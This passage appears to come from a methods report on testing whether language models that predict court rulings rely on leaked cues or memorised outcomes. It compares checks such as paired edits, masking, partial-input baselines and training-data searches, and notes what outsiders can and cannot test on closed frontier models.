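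Inconsistency isn't evidence of a leak either. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four versions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴), so random mistakes alone can produce a gap of this size.

Asking a model about the same case several times filters out lucky guesses. On a balanced set of court cases, a model that guesses at random will get 50 percent right on one try but only about 6 percent right four times in a row. Repetition does not filter out correct answers from a model that always answers "violation" or one that has memorized the ruling, because both give the same answer every time.

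The versions of each case therefore need different correct answers, as in the paired edits of the invented wage claim. Neither a rule that always gives the same answer nor a model that only recalls the original result can then get every version right. Running each version several times would also show whether a changed answer comes from the edit or from the model's ordinary error.

### What an outsider can test

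Many researchers can use a frontier model only by sending it text and reading the reply. The table lists the main checks for leaked answers, what each requires, and how a frontier model complicates it.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | Complication with a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority baseline and keyword scan | Texts and labels | None, since neither uses a model |
| Masking | Replies from several models | A model may supply the missing words from memory |
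| Paired edits | Replies, and a lawyer to check the edits | A model may keep to the ruling it remembers |
| Planted cue | Replies, with repeated runs | A model may ignore a hint that looks artificial |
| Case name alone | Replies | A model may recognise the facts but not the name |
| Cases after the cutoff | Dates of the rulings and a published cutoff | Few cases exist for the newest models |
| Word scores, such as integrated gradients | The model's weights | Developers of the strongest models keep these private |
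| Training again without the cues | The means to train the model | Pretraining costs far too much to repeat |
| Search for the ruling in the training data | The training data | Developers seldom release it |

Masking still needs several models, and the list of words to mask has to be updated as newer models appear. A list made with the help of an older model may miss cues that a newer one can use, just as GPT-5.6 got past the filter built with Haiku in the Ukrainian exam study.

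The partial-input baseline takes less work with a frontier language model, since the evaluator doesn't have to train a separate classifier. In *Puzzling-Bench*, the two best models scored 24 to 35 points lower without the puzzles' images, which is direct evidence that they were using the images. An evaluator of court-decision predictions could likewise withhold the facts and leave only the procedure, the names of the parties or the list of precedents. If the model's score barely fell, the facts would be contributing little to its predictions.

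Of the methods that are unavailable for frontier models, retraining without the cues, as Watson and colleagues did with the tribunal summaries, is the hardest to replace. Fine-tuning a frontier model on cleaned judgments would not be equivalent, because the model would keep whatever it learned about judicial phrasing during pretraining.

Researchers can run more tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can compute word scores for such a model, or compare its internal representations of a case with and without a cue. The results may not hold for a stronger closed model, which may use different cues.

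Developers could answer the memorisation question more directly than any outsider. An evaluator could send a list of case names and application numbers, and the developer could search the training data for each one and report whether it appears. The answers would reveal almost nothing else about the data. This search would miss copies that omit the application number and news reports that describe the ruling without it, so the developer should also search for distinctive sentences from each judgment.
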